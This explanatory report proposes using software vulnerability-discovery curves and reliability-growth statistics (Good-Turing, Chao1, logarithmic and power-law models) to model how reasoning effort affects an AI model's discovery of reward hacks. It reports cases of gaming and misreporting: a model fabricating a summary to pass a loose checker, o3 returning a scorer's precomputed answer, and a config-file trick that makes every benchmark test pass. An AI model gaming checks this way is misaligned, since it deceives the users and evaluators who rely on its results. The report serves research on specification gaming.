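# Vulnerability-discovery curves in fuzzing and penetration testing as a model of reasoning effort

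## What is a discovery curve, and how could it describe a model's reasoning?

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct things a search has found against the effort spent searching. Ecologists, for example, plot the number of species recorded in a forest against hours of fieldwork. People who look for security flaws in software draw these curves too, measuring effort in test inputs, machine time, working hours or the number of people looking. The count is cumulative, so the curve never falls, but its shape varies. Ten times the effort may bring ten times as many finds, just three more, or no new ones.

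Developers can vary how long an AI model reasons about a task before it answers, and as it reasons it may find ways to score well that nobody intended. This raises the similar question of whether a model that reasons ten times longer would find ten times as many. The little systematic work on this is recent. Software testers have been counting the vulnerabilities they find for much longer, so their discovery curves are worth trying as a model of reasoning effort.

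### How people search software

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions, most of which describe a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. An exploit is a working way to use such a flaw. For example, if a program copies a file's title into memory without checking its length, the missing check is the vulnerability. A file with an overlong title that lets an attacker take control of the program is the exploit.

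Fuzzing means automatically testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Miller and colleagues proposed the technique in 1990 (*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, 2025). A blackbox fuzzer uses no information about the program's internals; it may simply flip random bits in a sample file repeatedly. A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as the widely used AFL, also records which parts of the code each input runs. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more, so it gradually gets deeper into the program. Böhme reported in *STADS* (2018) that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects.

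In a penetration test, people or AI agents try to break into a system with its owner's permission, usually within a fixed time. The NIST definition in Open Risk Manual's *Penetration Testing* describes assessors "working under specific constraints". IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes some tests in which the assessors start with only the identity of the target, and others in which they have the source code and network diagrams. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for vulnerabilities they report. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, offers other federal agencies a bounty platform on which more serious flaws earn higher payments and the search ends when the money or the time runs out. More than 500 researchers took part in one such programme, Hack DHS, between December 2021 and February 2023.

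Böhme's paper connected this work to ecology. It treats a test input like an animal caught in a trap, whose species is whatever distinct thing the input reveals, such as a path through the code or a bug. Abundant species are revealed by many inputs and rare ones by few. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input reveals a new species. It equals the curve's expected slope at that point, so the curve flattens as new species become less likely.

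### Reasoning effort and unintended strategies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes out many tokens of reasoning before it answers. Reasoning effort is the amount it writes, usually counted in tokens, and developers can raise or lower it. According to OpenAI's documentation, its settings range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic offers a similar control for its Claude models.

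An unintended strategy satisfies a task's stated goal or measure but not its purpose. Using one is called specification gaming, or often reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defined it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that the evaluation gives a high score.

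In one simple example from their test settings, a model has to complete a set of tasks, each described in its own text file, and save the answers. One file, which should contain an article to summarise, is empty. According to the prompt, a piece of code will check loosely that every task has an answer in the right basic format. An honest worker would report the missing article. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, read the checking code, made up a summary, and passed the check.

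### The analogy

The proposal treats a model's deliberation as a search like the ones above. The task and its scoring correspond to the program, and a line of thought, meaning one approach the model considers or tries, corresponds to a test input. An unintended strategy corresponds to a bug. The crash detector corresponds to whatever shows the model that a strategy works, which might be a score it can compute, the text of the grading code, or only its own judgement.

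The idea has precedents. Schneier (2021), in *When AIs Start Hacking*, argued that AI systems would find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules much as hackers find flaws in software, if someone formalised the rules and the system got feedback on its performance. Krakovna and her co-authors had already compared a badly specified task to a simulator with bugs that a robot exploits.

Treating the task and its scoring as a program is the least speculative part. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated tool that audits AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) the way a security team audits software. It identified 219 distinct flaws across ten benchmarks, and its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, nine lines of code were enough to do this, because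 the testing software automatically loads a certain configuration file, and a file with that name can change every test result to a pass.

In the same audit, Wang and colleagues sort their 219 flaws into eight classes, one of which covers answers left where the agent can read them. A curve that counted classes could never rise above eight, even though a curve that counted individual flaws might still be climbing steeply. Anyone who draws a discovery curve for a model therefore has to decide beforehand what makes two strategies the same. Effort is also hard to measure. A fuzzer's inputs can be counted, but there is no agreed way to tell where one line of thought stops and another starts, so a model's effort has to be measured in tokens instead.

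For the crash detector, some evidence suggests that it matters how clearly a model can see what earns points. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a group that tests AI models, compared two sets of tasks given to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on the set where the model could see the entire scoring function. METR offers this visibility as one possible reason, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model differed. The detector can also give false alarms. On one programming task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored within reach and wrote code to read them, when no answers were there.

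The idea that a model's reasoning follows the discovery curves of a software search still has to be tested, and it could fail at any of the four correspondences. A fuzzer is only meant to break the program, whereas a model spends most of its thinking on how to do the task, and each line of thought builds on earlier ones.

### Four shapes

S is the number of distinct finds after n units of effort. Under steady growth, S is proportional to n, so each further unit of effort yields about as many finds as the one before. Under a power law with an exponent below one, S is proportional to n raised to that exponent, so every doubling of effort multiplies S by the same factor, which is less than two. Under logarithmic growth, every doubling of effort adds the same number of finds. At saturation, the curve levels off because little remains that this searcher can find, though a different searcher might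 still find more.

The table shows how an invented search that has found 10 things after 1,000 units of effort would continue under each curve shape. A hundredfold range of effort is plausible for a reasoning model, since it roughly matches the range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

| Shape | Rule used here | Finds at 1,000 units | Finds at 10,000 | Finds at 100,000 | Extra effort for the 11th find |
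|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | n / 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 10 × √(n / 1,000) | 10 | 32 | 100 | 210 |
| Logarithmic | log₂ n | 10 | 13 | 17 | about 1,000 |
| Saturating, ceiling of 12 | 12 × (1 − e^(−n/558)) | 10 | 12 | 12 | about 390 |

At 1,000 units the four searches look the same, but at 100,000 the largest count is more than 80 times the smallest. The last column can mislead. The saturating search reaches its 11th find well before the logarithmic one and stays ahead until about 4,000 units, even though it will soon have almost nothing left to find. An observer who watched only the next couple of finds would wrongly rank it above the logarithmic search.

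The results also depend on the constants chosen for each curve. With an exponent of 0.8, the power law gives about 400 finds at 100,000 units, and with 0.2 it gives 25. The ceiling matters even more. If it is raised from 12 to 1,000, with 10 finds still at 1,000 units, the saturating search has 96 finds at 10,000 units, compared with 100 for steady growth. The difference becomes clear only at 100,000 units, with about 630 finds compared with 1,000. A nearly straight curve is thus weak evidence that a search will stay productive, because a saturating search also looks nearly straight while it is far from its ceiling.

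*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, simulates wartime codebreakers recovering three-letter keys from messages. Some keys are much more likely than others. After 2,000 messages, the codebreakers have seen 1,009 different keys. The plot of keys against messages looks almost straight, but it must eventually flatten because only 17,576 keys exist. It already bends somewhat, since the codebreakers found 72 keys in a run of 100 messages and only 14 times as many in 20 times as many messages.

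Plotting the curve on different axes helps to tell the shapes apart. Steady growth is a straight line on ordinary axes. Logarithmic growth is straight when only the effort axis is logarithmic, and a power law is straight when both axes are. Real searches vary in shape. Böhme noted that fuzzing stops making progress on certain programs after a few hours but continues for days on others, and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly logarithmically. The shape depends largely on the mix of easy and hard flaws.

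### Three questions that get confused

A discovery curve shows how many distinct exploits a search finds, but not how soon it finds a particular one or whether the searcher then uses it.

The difference between number and timing is partly arithmetic. Suppose each unit of effort has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a particular exploit, independently of the other units. The chance of having found it is then 39% after 1,000 units and over 99% after 10,000. Over the same range, the logarithmic search in the table goes from 10 finds to 13. A flattening curve therefore offers little reassurance about one specific loophole, such as the file that turns every failed test into a pass.

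In 2020 Böhme and colleagues proposed an empirical law of fuzzing. As *UltraFuzz* (2020) restates it, finding the same bugs faster takes proportionally more machines, while finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more. The law may not hold for every set-up. In the *UltraFuzz* experiments, fuzzers that shared their work sped up more than the added machines alone would explain.

Whether a model uses an exploit depends on more than whether it has found one. METR asked o3 to write a fast piece of graphics-processor code, and o3 instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed. When asked ten times whether such a plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. A different model might recognise the same loophole and not use it, and many measurements would miss the discovery. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering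 tasks, the auditors count an exploit attempt only when the agent carries out the action, partly because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. That rule is sensible for an audit, but it leaves out exploits that an agent finds and doesn't use.

More reasoning could make a model use exploits more or less often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that if exploits are a kind of reflex, a model with more time may reconsider and not use them, but if exploits come from deliberate planning, more time should make them more common. Their settings are mostly suited to studying whether a model chooses to use an exploit, because they kept the exploits easy to carry out. In the task with the empty file, the prompt describes the loose check, so the model has very little left to discover. If longer reasoning raised the rate of made-up summaries in that task, the most likely explanation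 would be that the model had become more willing to use a loophole it could already see.

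## What do software-reliability models predict about the next bug?

Software-reliability growth models are formulas that engineers fit to the failures seen in testing to forecast how many more will come. Testers normally fix a bug once it has caused a failure, so failures become rarer as testing continues, and reliability "grows". The oldest of these models predate fuzzing by decades, and their predictions differ on whether testers will eventually stop finding bugs. Most of the disagreement is about how much a program's bugs differ in how easy they are to trigger.

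### One formula

Suppose that each unit of effort has a small, fixed chance λ_i of hitting bug i. This chance is the bug's rate. The probability that t units of effort all miss the bug is about e^(−λ_i t), so the expected number of distinct bugs found is

N(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λ_i t)),

with one term in the sum for each bug. Each term is the chance of having found that bug by then, and it rises from 0 towards 1. The slope of the curve, Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i t), is the expected number of new bugs from the next unit of effort.

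Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a report for NASA, showed that many of the best-known models are special cases of this formula. The formula assumes that each bug's rate stays constant and that bugs turn up independently of each other. Both assumptions are reasonable for a program that processes separate, randomly chosen inputs, where a bug that affects one input in a million has a rate of one in a million. They are still approximations, and Miller mentions a NASA experiment in which a program with two bugs could fail more often than the two bugs would separately.

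The rates also depend on who is searching, since a tester who never tries a feature has a rate of zero for the bugs in it. For a reasoning model, λ_i would be the chance per token of finding a particular unintended strategy, and that chance may well change as the reasoning proceeds.

Every term in the slope shrinks as t grows, so a search that meets the assumptions can never speed up. Miller proved the stronger result that the slope's successive derivatives alternate in sign, so the slope falls and flattens as it falls. Almost any curve with this property can arise from some mixture of rates, so the formula allows everything from a quick stop to nearly steady growth.

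### How the mixture of rates decides the shape

In the simplest mixture, all *a* bugs have the same rate *b*, and the formula becomes N(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), which saturates quickly. If half the bugs have turned up after 1,000 units of effort, three quarters will have turned up after 2,000, and over 99% after 7,000.

Suppose the rates are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that there are as many bugs with rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in two million. After t units of effort, the search has found nearly all the bugs with rates well above 1/t and hardly any with rates well below it. Each doubling of effort halves this threshold and adds the same number of bugs, so the total grows logarithmically. If there are k bugs for every factor of e (about 2.7) in the rate, the slope of the curve is k/t, and N(t) rises as k ln t.

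Suppose 1,000 bugs are spread evenly over 32 doublings of rarity, from bugs that almost any input hits to bugs that about one input in 4.3 billion hits. Each doubling then contains about 31 bugs.

| Inputs tried | Expected bugs found | Found in the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 339 | 31 |
| about 1 million | 651 | 31 |
| about 270 million | 898 | 30 |
| about 1.1 billion | 953 | 26 |
| about 4.3 billion | 990 | 15 |
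| about 17 billion | almost 1,000 | 2 |

A team that stopped at a million inputs would have seen a steady 31 new bugs per doubling of inputs, with no sign that the number of bugs was limited. The curve bends only when testing gets close to the rarest bugs. Some fuzzing measurements look like the straight part of this curve.

A power law appears when rare bugs are more numerous still. If each halving of the rate contains 41% more bugs than the one before, each doubling of effort also finds 41% more than the previous doubling, and N(t) grows as the square root of t. More generally, if the number of bugs grows by a factor of 2^β with each halving of the rate, N(t) grows as t^β, for β between 0 and 1. As β approaches 1, the rate of discovery approaches a constant, because there are so many extremely rare bugs that finding some of them doesn't noticeably reduce the supply.

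### Finite and unbounded models

The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 assumes a fixed number of bugs, each with the same failure rate. Each fix therefore lowers the program's failure rate by the same amount, until it reaches zero. The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 gives the same curve for the average number of bugs found by time t, a(1 − e^(−bt)). According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the main difference is that Jelinski-Moranda treats the initial number of bugs as fixed, while Goel-Okumoto treats it as random with expected value a. Miller showed that data from a single test run cannot distinguish the two models.

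In the Musa-Okumoto model of 1984, each find lowers the failure rate by a constant fraction instead of a constant amount. Early fixes therefore lower the rate more than later ones, and it never reaches zero. The curve is N(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1), where λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ is roughly the fraction removed by each find. Once t is large, every doubling of effort adds (ln 2)/θ finds, so a θ of about 0.022 gives the 31 per doubling in the example above. J. T. Duane's 1964 model, which came from aerospace engineering, is a power law and also puts no ceiling on the number of finds.

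The logarithmic model assumes an unlimited supply of bugs, which sounds implausible for a program of finite length. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) gives the usual justification, that fixing one fault can introduce another. Miller offered a second, that an infinite model can be a convenient approximation when the number of bugs is large but finite. Only the second applies if nobody changes the program during the search, as when an AI model looks for loopholes in a fixed task. In that case, the logarithmic curve describes a long middle stretch of the search but doesn't predict where that stretch ends.

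### How widely the rates of real bugs vary

The best-known evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of faults in IBM's system software. According to Bev Littlewood's slides for ICSE (2005), a software-engineering conference, more than 60% of the faults were "5000-year" bugs, which each appeared on average once in 5,000 years of use. IBM came across them only because so many customers were running the software. Ladkin (2005) gives a smaller share for the same threshold, a third of the reports. On either account, a large share of the bugs customers found were ones that a single user would almost never meet. Adams also concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of defects that showed up often, which users found early.

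Equal rates cannot produce this pattern, and more controlled experiments also found unequal rates. In experiments for NASA that Miller describes, P. M. Nagel and colleagues had two programs written for each specification and debugged each program 50 times from the same starting point. This let them estimate each bug's rate separately. The rates roughly formed a geometric sequence, with each bug rarer than the one before by a constant factor. That factor varied considerably between programmers.

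If bugs' failure rates form a geometric sequence, they are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so the number of bugs found grows logarithmically with use. Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, found a geometric sequence in older telecommunications projects at Siemens, where each bug's rate was between 0.92 and 0.96 times that of the next more common bug. At those ratios, every doubling of use would reveal between 8 and 17 more bugs.

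The exact form of the spread is less certain, and Adams's own data have been read in two ways. His IBM colleague R. W. Phillips had noticed that the number of errors at each rate followed an inverse power of the rate, which leads to a power-law discovery curve. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, interpreted the same tables as a mixture, in which the more common bugs fit a curve that grows as the square root of effort and the rarer ones fit logarithmic growth.

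Robert Mullen later found that a log-normal distribution fits Adams's data better than the power law, according to *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003). In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. A plausible explanation is that an input must pass many branches to reach a bug deep in a program. The chance of reaching the bug is the product of the chances at each branch, and products of many random factors tend towards a log-normal distribution.

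Bishop and Bloomfield checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The execution frequencies of its code blocks were close to log-normal, although the fit was poor at the extremes. The rates of 28 known faults also roughly matched the prediction, but such a small sample gives little information about the rarest bugs, which determine the long-run shape of the curve.

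For several IBM and Stratus operating-system products, Mullen estimated the standard deviation to be mostly around 3 on the natural-log scale, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 20 in the rate. The bell curve is fairly flat across its middle, so a discovery curve from such a program would look logarithmic over a factor of a few hundred in effort and then slowly bend. A searcher in the middle stretch could easily mistake it for unlimited logarithmic growth.

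### The 1/t law and the worst case

If bugs' failure rates are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the chance E that the t-th test finds a bug is k/t, where k is a constant smaller than the initial number of bugs. Brady and his co-authors argued that this should be normal for large systems. Testers remove each bug they hit, so the number remaining falls at the rate E. Because the supply of bugs is finite, E × t cannot exceed k. Using an argument borrowed from thermodynamics, they concluded that E × t stays close to k over a wide range of t, from above the initial number of bugs to far below the number of possible inputs.

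The ceiling on E × t is sound, but whether a large system stays near it depends on the program. If all bugs have equal rates, E × t rises to a peak and then falls sharply. Brady and colleagues set this case aside mainly because large systems are known to be hard to debug and because Adams's data fit a wide spread of bug rates. The 1/t law is therefore best treated as an empirical regularity with a theoretical explanation.

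If it holds, the average wait for the next failure is t/k. Testing for ten times as long makes the average wait ten times as long, and no faster improvement is possible. This agrees with a rule of thumb from safety engineering, cited by Brady and his co-authors, that a team must test for at least 10,000 hours to get 10,000 hours between failures. With the k of about 45 in the 1,000-bug example, reaching that target would take 450,000 hours of testing.

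A related result needs no assumption about how the rates are spread. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, proved that a program that started with N bugs has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t) after t units of use, where e is about 2.718. The derivation takes three steps:

1. A bug with rate λ survives t units of testing with probability e^(−λt). If it survives, it causes failures at rate λ. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore λe^(−λt).
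2. This contribution is small for common bugs, which testing has almost certainly removed, and small for very rare ones, which hardly ever cause trouble. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero puts the maximum at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e·t).
3. No bug can contribute more than this, so N bugs contribute at most N/(e·t).

With 1,000 initial bugs and a million inputs, the bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is about 1 in 2,700. If the bugs' rates are spread evenly over 32 doublings, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, well below the bound. A program would reach the bound only if all 1,000 bugs had a rate of exactly one in a million. Even that program would fall below the bound at any other amount of testing, because the worst possible rate changes with the number of inputs.

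The bound applies to the average over many possible outcomes. A single bug at the worst rate has a 37% chance of surviving, which leaves an actual failure rate of 1/t, and a 63% chance of being gone. The bound also assumes that testers fix a bug the first time it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) showed in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* that if a fix typically takes d failures, the bound is d times as high. The bound also requires someone to supply N, and it makes no use of the failures observed so far.

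The 2002 paper extended the theory to longer periods. If a program had one bug and has run for time t, the chance that it runs for another t without hitting that bug is at least 75%. On a discovery curve, this means that doubling the effort at any stage can be expected to find at most a quarter of the bugs present at the start. With a log-normal spread and a standard deviation of 3, the limit falls to about 9%. The result is useful for a reasoning model because it does not require knowing which strategies are easy. It would still require a fixed list of strategies and constant rates, and neither is established.

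### Why calendar time is a poor stand-in for effort

In the formulas above, t is effort, but public records of vulnerabilities usually contain only dates. Plotting finds against time instead of effort can change the curve's apparent shape. Suppose the program with 31 finds per doubling attracts enough new searchers that total effort doubles every month. The cumulative finds then rise in a straight line, by 31 a month, which looks like steady growth. If most of the searchers then leave, the line flattens, which looks like saturation even though the remaining bugs are no harder to hit than before.

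Data on effort are rare. One contributor to the mailing-list thread *What do we know about software reliability* notes that most fault data come without any measure of usage. Adams had one because IBM charged customers by machine use. More recent data sets count downloads or page views, which are rough substitutes for usage. Wagner and Fischer used calendar time for Siemens field trials only because usage was constant. They also point out that a test case counts for more than an ordinary use of the system, since testers choose cases likely to fail.

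Many curves plotted against dates are S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The mixture formula cannot produce an S, because its slope only falls. Mitsuru Ohba explained the S-shaped version of the Goel-Okumoto model, a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)), by proposing that bugs depend on each other, for instance because one has to be fixed before another can appear. But *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) notes that the S-shape generally appears when people measure calendar time, which suggests that changing effort is often the cause.

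In 2005, Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya built the best-known model of vulnerability discovery, a logistic model in which the number of vulnerabilities found, y, grows at the rate Ay(B − y). B is the eventual total and A sets the pace. Discovery is slow at first because few people know the product. It speeds up as the product becomes popular, then slows again as vulnerabilities run out and users move to newer versions. The solution at time t is y = B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1), where C depends on the starting point. Growth is fastest when half the vulnerabilities have been found. The model does not measure attention to the product directly, but uses the factor y as a proxy for it.

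Their effort-based version estimates search effort by adding up the number of computers running the product each month, and uses the total E in place of time. The curve becomes y = B(1 − e^(−λE)), with a single rate λ for all vulnerabilities, which is the Goel-Okumoto formula again. The S-shaped curve in calendar time becomes an ordinary saturating curve when plotted against effort. The number of installed computers is only a proxy for searching, though. More installations make a product a more attractive target, but most of the computers' owners are not looking for flaws.

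Fabio Massacci and Viet Hung Nguyen tested such models independently on vulnerability data from web browsers. In their 2012 comparison, the logistic model did best overall, and a model based on the 1/t law of Brady and his co-authors fitted badly. In 2014 they reported that a straight line was the best choice for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and logistic models after that. These results are useful for forecasting next year's browser vulnerabilities, but they are weak evidence against the 1/t law. The law concerns effort, while the tests used calendar time, and interest in a browser changes a great deal after its release.

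In 2007, Andy Ozment argued that most work on vulnerability discovery models was theoretically unsound because researchers defined vulnerabilities inconsistently and assumed that discoveries were independent. People who find one flaw often look for similar ones nearby, so one discovery can raise the rate of the next. An AI model that finds one way around a grading script might also look for similar ones.

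In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found that weekly bug discoveries across 35 bounty programmes fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, more slowly than the 1/t law predicts. But t was measured in weeks, and researchers were moving to newer programmes during that time. The exponent therefore reflects both the difficulty of the remaining bugs and the number of people still looking, and the two effects are hard to separate.

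Counting tokens avoids the worst of this problem for reasoning models, because a token is much closer to a test input than a month is. But a model that spends its first few thousand tokens reading the task would still start slowly, and its curve could be S-shaped for that reason alone.

### Why opposite forecasts can fit the same data

Even with a good measure of effort, a short record of failures is little help in predicting the long run. In *A Nonparametric Software Reliability Growth Model*, Miller and Sofer (1988) tested this by simulation. They generated 400 records from each of 16 known curves, with an average of 40 failures in the first 100 units of time. They then fitted a saturating, a logarithmic and a power-law model to each record and forecast the number of failures in the next 25 units. The table shows the average forecasts for three of the curves.

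| Curve that generated the data | True expected finds | Saturating forecast | Logarithmic forecast | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Logarithmic | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Power law | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The correct model is nearly right on average, but a wrong one can miss by a factor of two or more, even though the forecast extends only 25% beyond the data. Choosing the model that fits best helps, but for these three curves it still left typical errors of between 29% and 53%.

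The models' predictions differ much more over longer periods. The saturating and logarithmic curves in the table both have about 40 finds after 100 units, and both predict 3.2 more in the next 25. Over the first 100 units they never differ by more than six finds, and chance alone would often move the count by about four. But the saturating curve never exceeds 49 finds, while the logarithmic one reaches 74 after 1,000 units and nearly 110 after 10,000.

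Miller had explained why this happens. The saturating, logarithmic and power-law models belong to one family, and changing a single shape parameter turns one gradually into another. There is no sharp boundary between a finite and an infinite supply of bugs, so a finite model and an infinite one can be almost identical over any limited stretch of data. An infinite model may even, by chance, fit data from a finite pool better than the correct finite model does.

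No model has been clearly best on real projects. Wagner and Fischer compared their geometric model with four established ones on data from the US Department of Defense and Siemens. Theirs did consistently well, but other models did better on particular projects. Miller and Sofer proposed fitting any curve that the mixture formula allows, rather than committing to one model. In most of their simulations, this method gave better forecasts than a wrong model but worse forecasts than the right one.

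Extending the search by a factor of ten or a hundred distinguishes the shapes more reliably, because the curves separate as effort multiplies. When that would take too much effort, a searcher can use information missing from the total count, such as how many bugs have been found only once.

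## Can searchers estimate how much they have not yet found?

Searchers can estimate this to some extent from how often each find has turned up. If a fuzzer keeps hitting the same behaviours, it has probably seen most of what it can reach. If many behaviours have turned up only once, others that are equally rare have probably not turned up yet. Ecologists built statistical methods on this idea, and Böhme adapted them to software testing.

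### Testing as the discovery of species

Böhme's species can be any distinct feature that a computer can recognise in a test run, so testers can count paths through the code as well as bugs. Each species has some probability of appearing in any one input, and this probability is like a bug's rate in the mixture formula.

Bug counts alone are a poor measure of progress because bugs are so rare that a search may have found none whether it is nearly complete or has barely started. Paths through the code are far more numerous, so counting them shows whether a search is still reaching new behaviour even when it has found no bugs. Böhme's main hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species, such as paths, is in the rare species that the search has already found. If so, a path that a million inputs have followed gives hardly any clue about what is missing.

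Suppose a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs and observed 500 species, 40 of them exactly once (singletons) and 20 exactly twice (doubletons).

### The chance that the next input reveals something new

The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of inputs. In the example it is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so the fuzzer should need about 250 more inputs to find its next species. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good worked on the method with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker and published it in 1953.

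The estimate works because the next input is as random as any of the 10,000 already tried. If one of those is removed at random, its species will be missing from the other 9,999 only if the input was a singleton, as 40 of the 10,000 are. The next input should therefore belong to a new species about equally often.

The reasoning is almost exact. For a species with probability p, the chance that n inputs miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Summing this over all species gives the expected discovery probability. The expected number of singletons among n + 1 inputs is n + 1 times the same sum, because a species' only appearance could fall on any of those inputs. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, uses this identity, which holds for any species probabilities as long as they stay fixed and the inputs are independent.

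A tester could instead look at the time since the last find, which the fuzzer AFL displays. Böhme compared the two measures while fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier, and after 24 hours only 31 seconds earlier, as if the search were speeding up. But the number of singletons had fallen from 447 in 63.6 million inputs to 95 in 124.8 million, so the expected wait for a new path had risen from about 142,000 inputs to 1.3 million. Over the next six days, the fuzzer found only about 300 more paths, on top of roughly 5,100.

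### What a search without bugs shows about risk

Residual risk is the chance that the next input reveals a bug when none has turned up so far. Any bug the fuzzer could still find would then belong to an undiscovered species, so the discovery probability is an upper limit on the residual risk. In the example, the residual risk is at most about 0.4%. This limit covers only bugs that this fuzzer can trigger and its crash detector can recognise.

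In this example, the record of failures alone gives a tighter limit on residual risk than the species count does, although Böhme argued that species counts give more accurate estimates than older methods that use only that record. If 3 inputs in 10,000 triggered a bug, a run of 10,000 independent inputs would have had a 95% chance of hitting one. The run found no bugs, so the risk is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, less than a tenth of the Good-Turing limit. The species count is more useful for telling whether the fuzzer is still entering unfamiliar code, where the next bug may be.

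### How many species are left

Anne Chao's 1984 estimator, Chao1, estimates the total number of species as S_obs + f₁²/(2f₂), where S_obs is the number of species seen so far, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. In the example this is 500 + 40²/(2 × 20) = 540, so about 40 species are still missing.

The formula is easiest to understand when all the rare species are equally rare, each expected to appear λ times in the sample. The numbers of species seen zero times, once and twice should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With 40 singletons and 20 doubletons, λ is 1, so about 40 species are unseen. If some rare species are rarer than others, the true number of unseen species is on average larger than the estimate, because the rarest species mostly go unseen and add little to the singleton and doubleton counts. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound on the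 total, although chance can push any single estimate above the true total. With 40 singletons but 15 doubletons instead of 20, the estimate of unseen species would be 53, and with 25 doubletons it would be 32.

In the libjpeg-turbo run, the formula estimated a total of about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate now looks too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

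### How much further effort would find

Good-Toulmin extrapolation estimates how many new species a longer search would find. If the search continues for t times the effort already spent, the expected number of new species is

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + …,

where f₃ is the number of species seen three times, and so on. The first term assumes that the search keeps finding new species at its current rate. The second subtracts something because each find leaves fewer species to discover, and the later terms refine that correction.

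If 7 species in the example appeared three times and 2 appeared four times, the first four terms give a forecast of 40 − 20 + 7 − 2 = 25 new species from another 10,000 inputs. For another 30,000 inputs (t = 3), they give −33, which is impossible. When t exceeds 1, the later terms grow so fast that small chance differences in the counts can change the forecast greatly. At t = 2, for example, one species more or less in f₁₀ changes it by 1,024.

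Statisticians therefore use smoothed versions that shrink the later terms. One common version multiplies the term for species seen s times by the probability of at least s successes in k trials, each with success probability 1/(t + 1). With k set to 4, the same counts give a plausible forecast of 44 new species from the extra 30,000 inputs.

Smoothing extends the range of the forecast, but only up to a limit. Böhme reports that in 2016 Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu proved that reliable extrapolation is possible up to a total effort of roughly log n times the original sample of size n, and that no method can guarantee more. With natural logarithms, a sample of 10,000 supports a forecast to about 9 times the effort already spent, and a sample of a billion to only about 21 times. Ecologists are more cautious and usually stop at twice the sample size.

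Estimates of the total can be far too low because a sample may contain almost none of the very rare species. If the program in the example also contained a million more species that together accounted for one input in 10,000, they would probably add only one singleton to the sample, so the estimate would hardly change. Yet a search a million times longer would find most of them.

### When the search changes as it learns

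All these estimators assume that each species keeps the same probability throughout the search. A coverage-guided (greybox) fuzzer violates this assumption by design, because each input it saves raises the chance of reaching neighbouring code. The resulting error in the estimates is called adaptive bias.

For example, many programs reject any file that doesn't begin with a particular marker. A fuzzer may need a very long time to produce the marker by chance, and until then the singletons provide no evidence of the code behind this check. Once the fuzzer has saved a file with the right marker, it may easily reach hundreds of new paths. Böhme's forecasts for libjpeg-turbo show the effect. After one minute, he forecast that the fuzzer would have run 71.5% of the program's statements by the ten-minute mark, and it had run 70.5%. After ten minutes, he forecast 71.7% for the fifteen-minute mark,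 but the actual figure was 83.3%.

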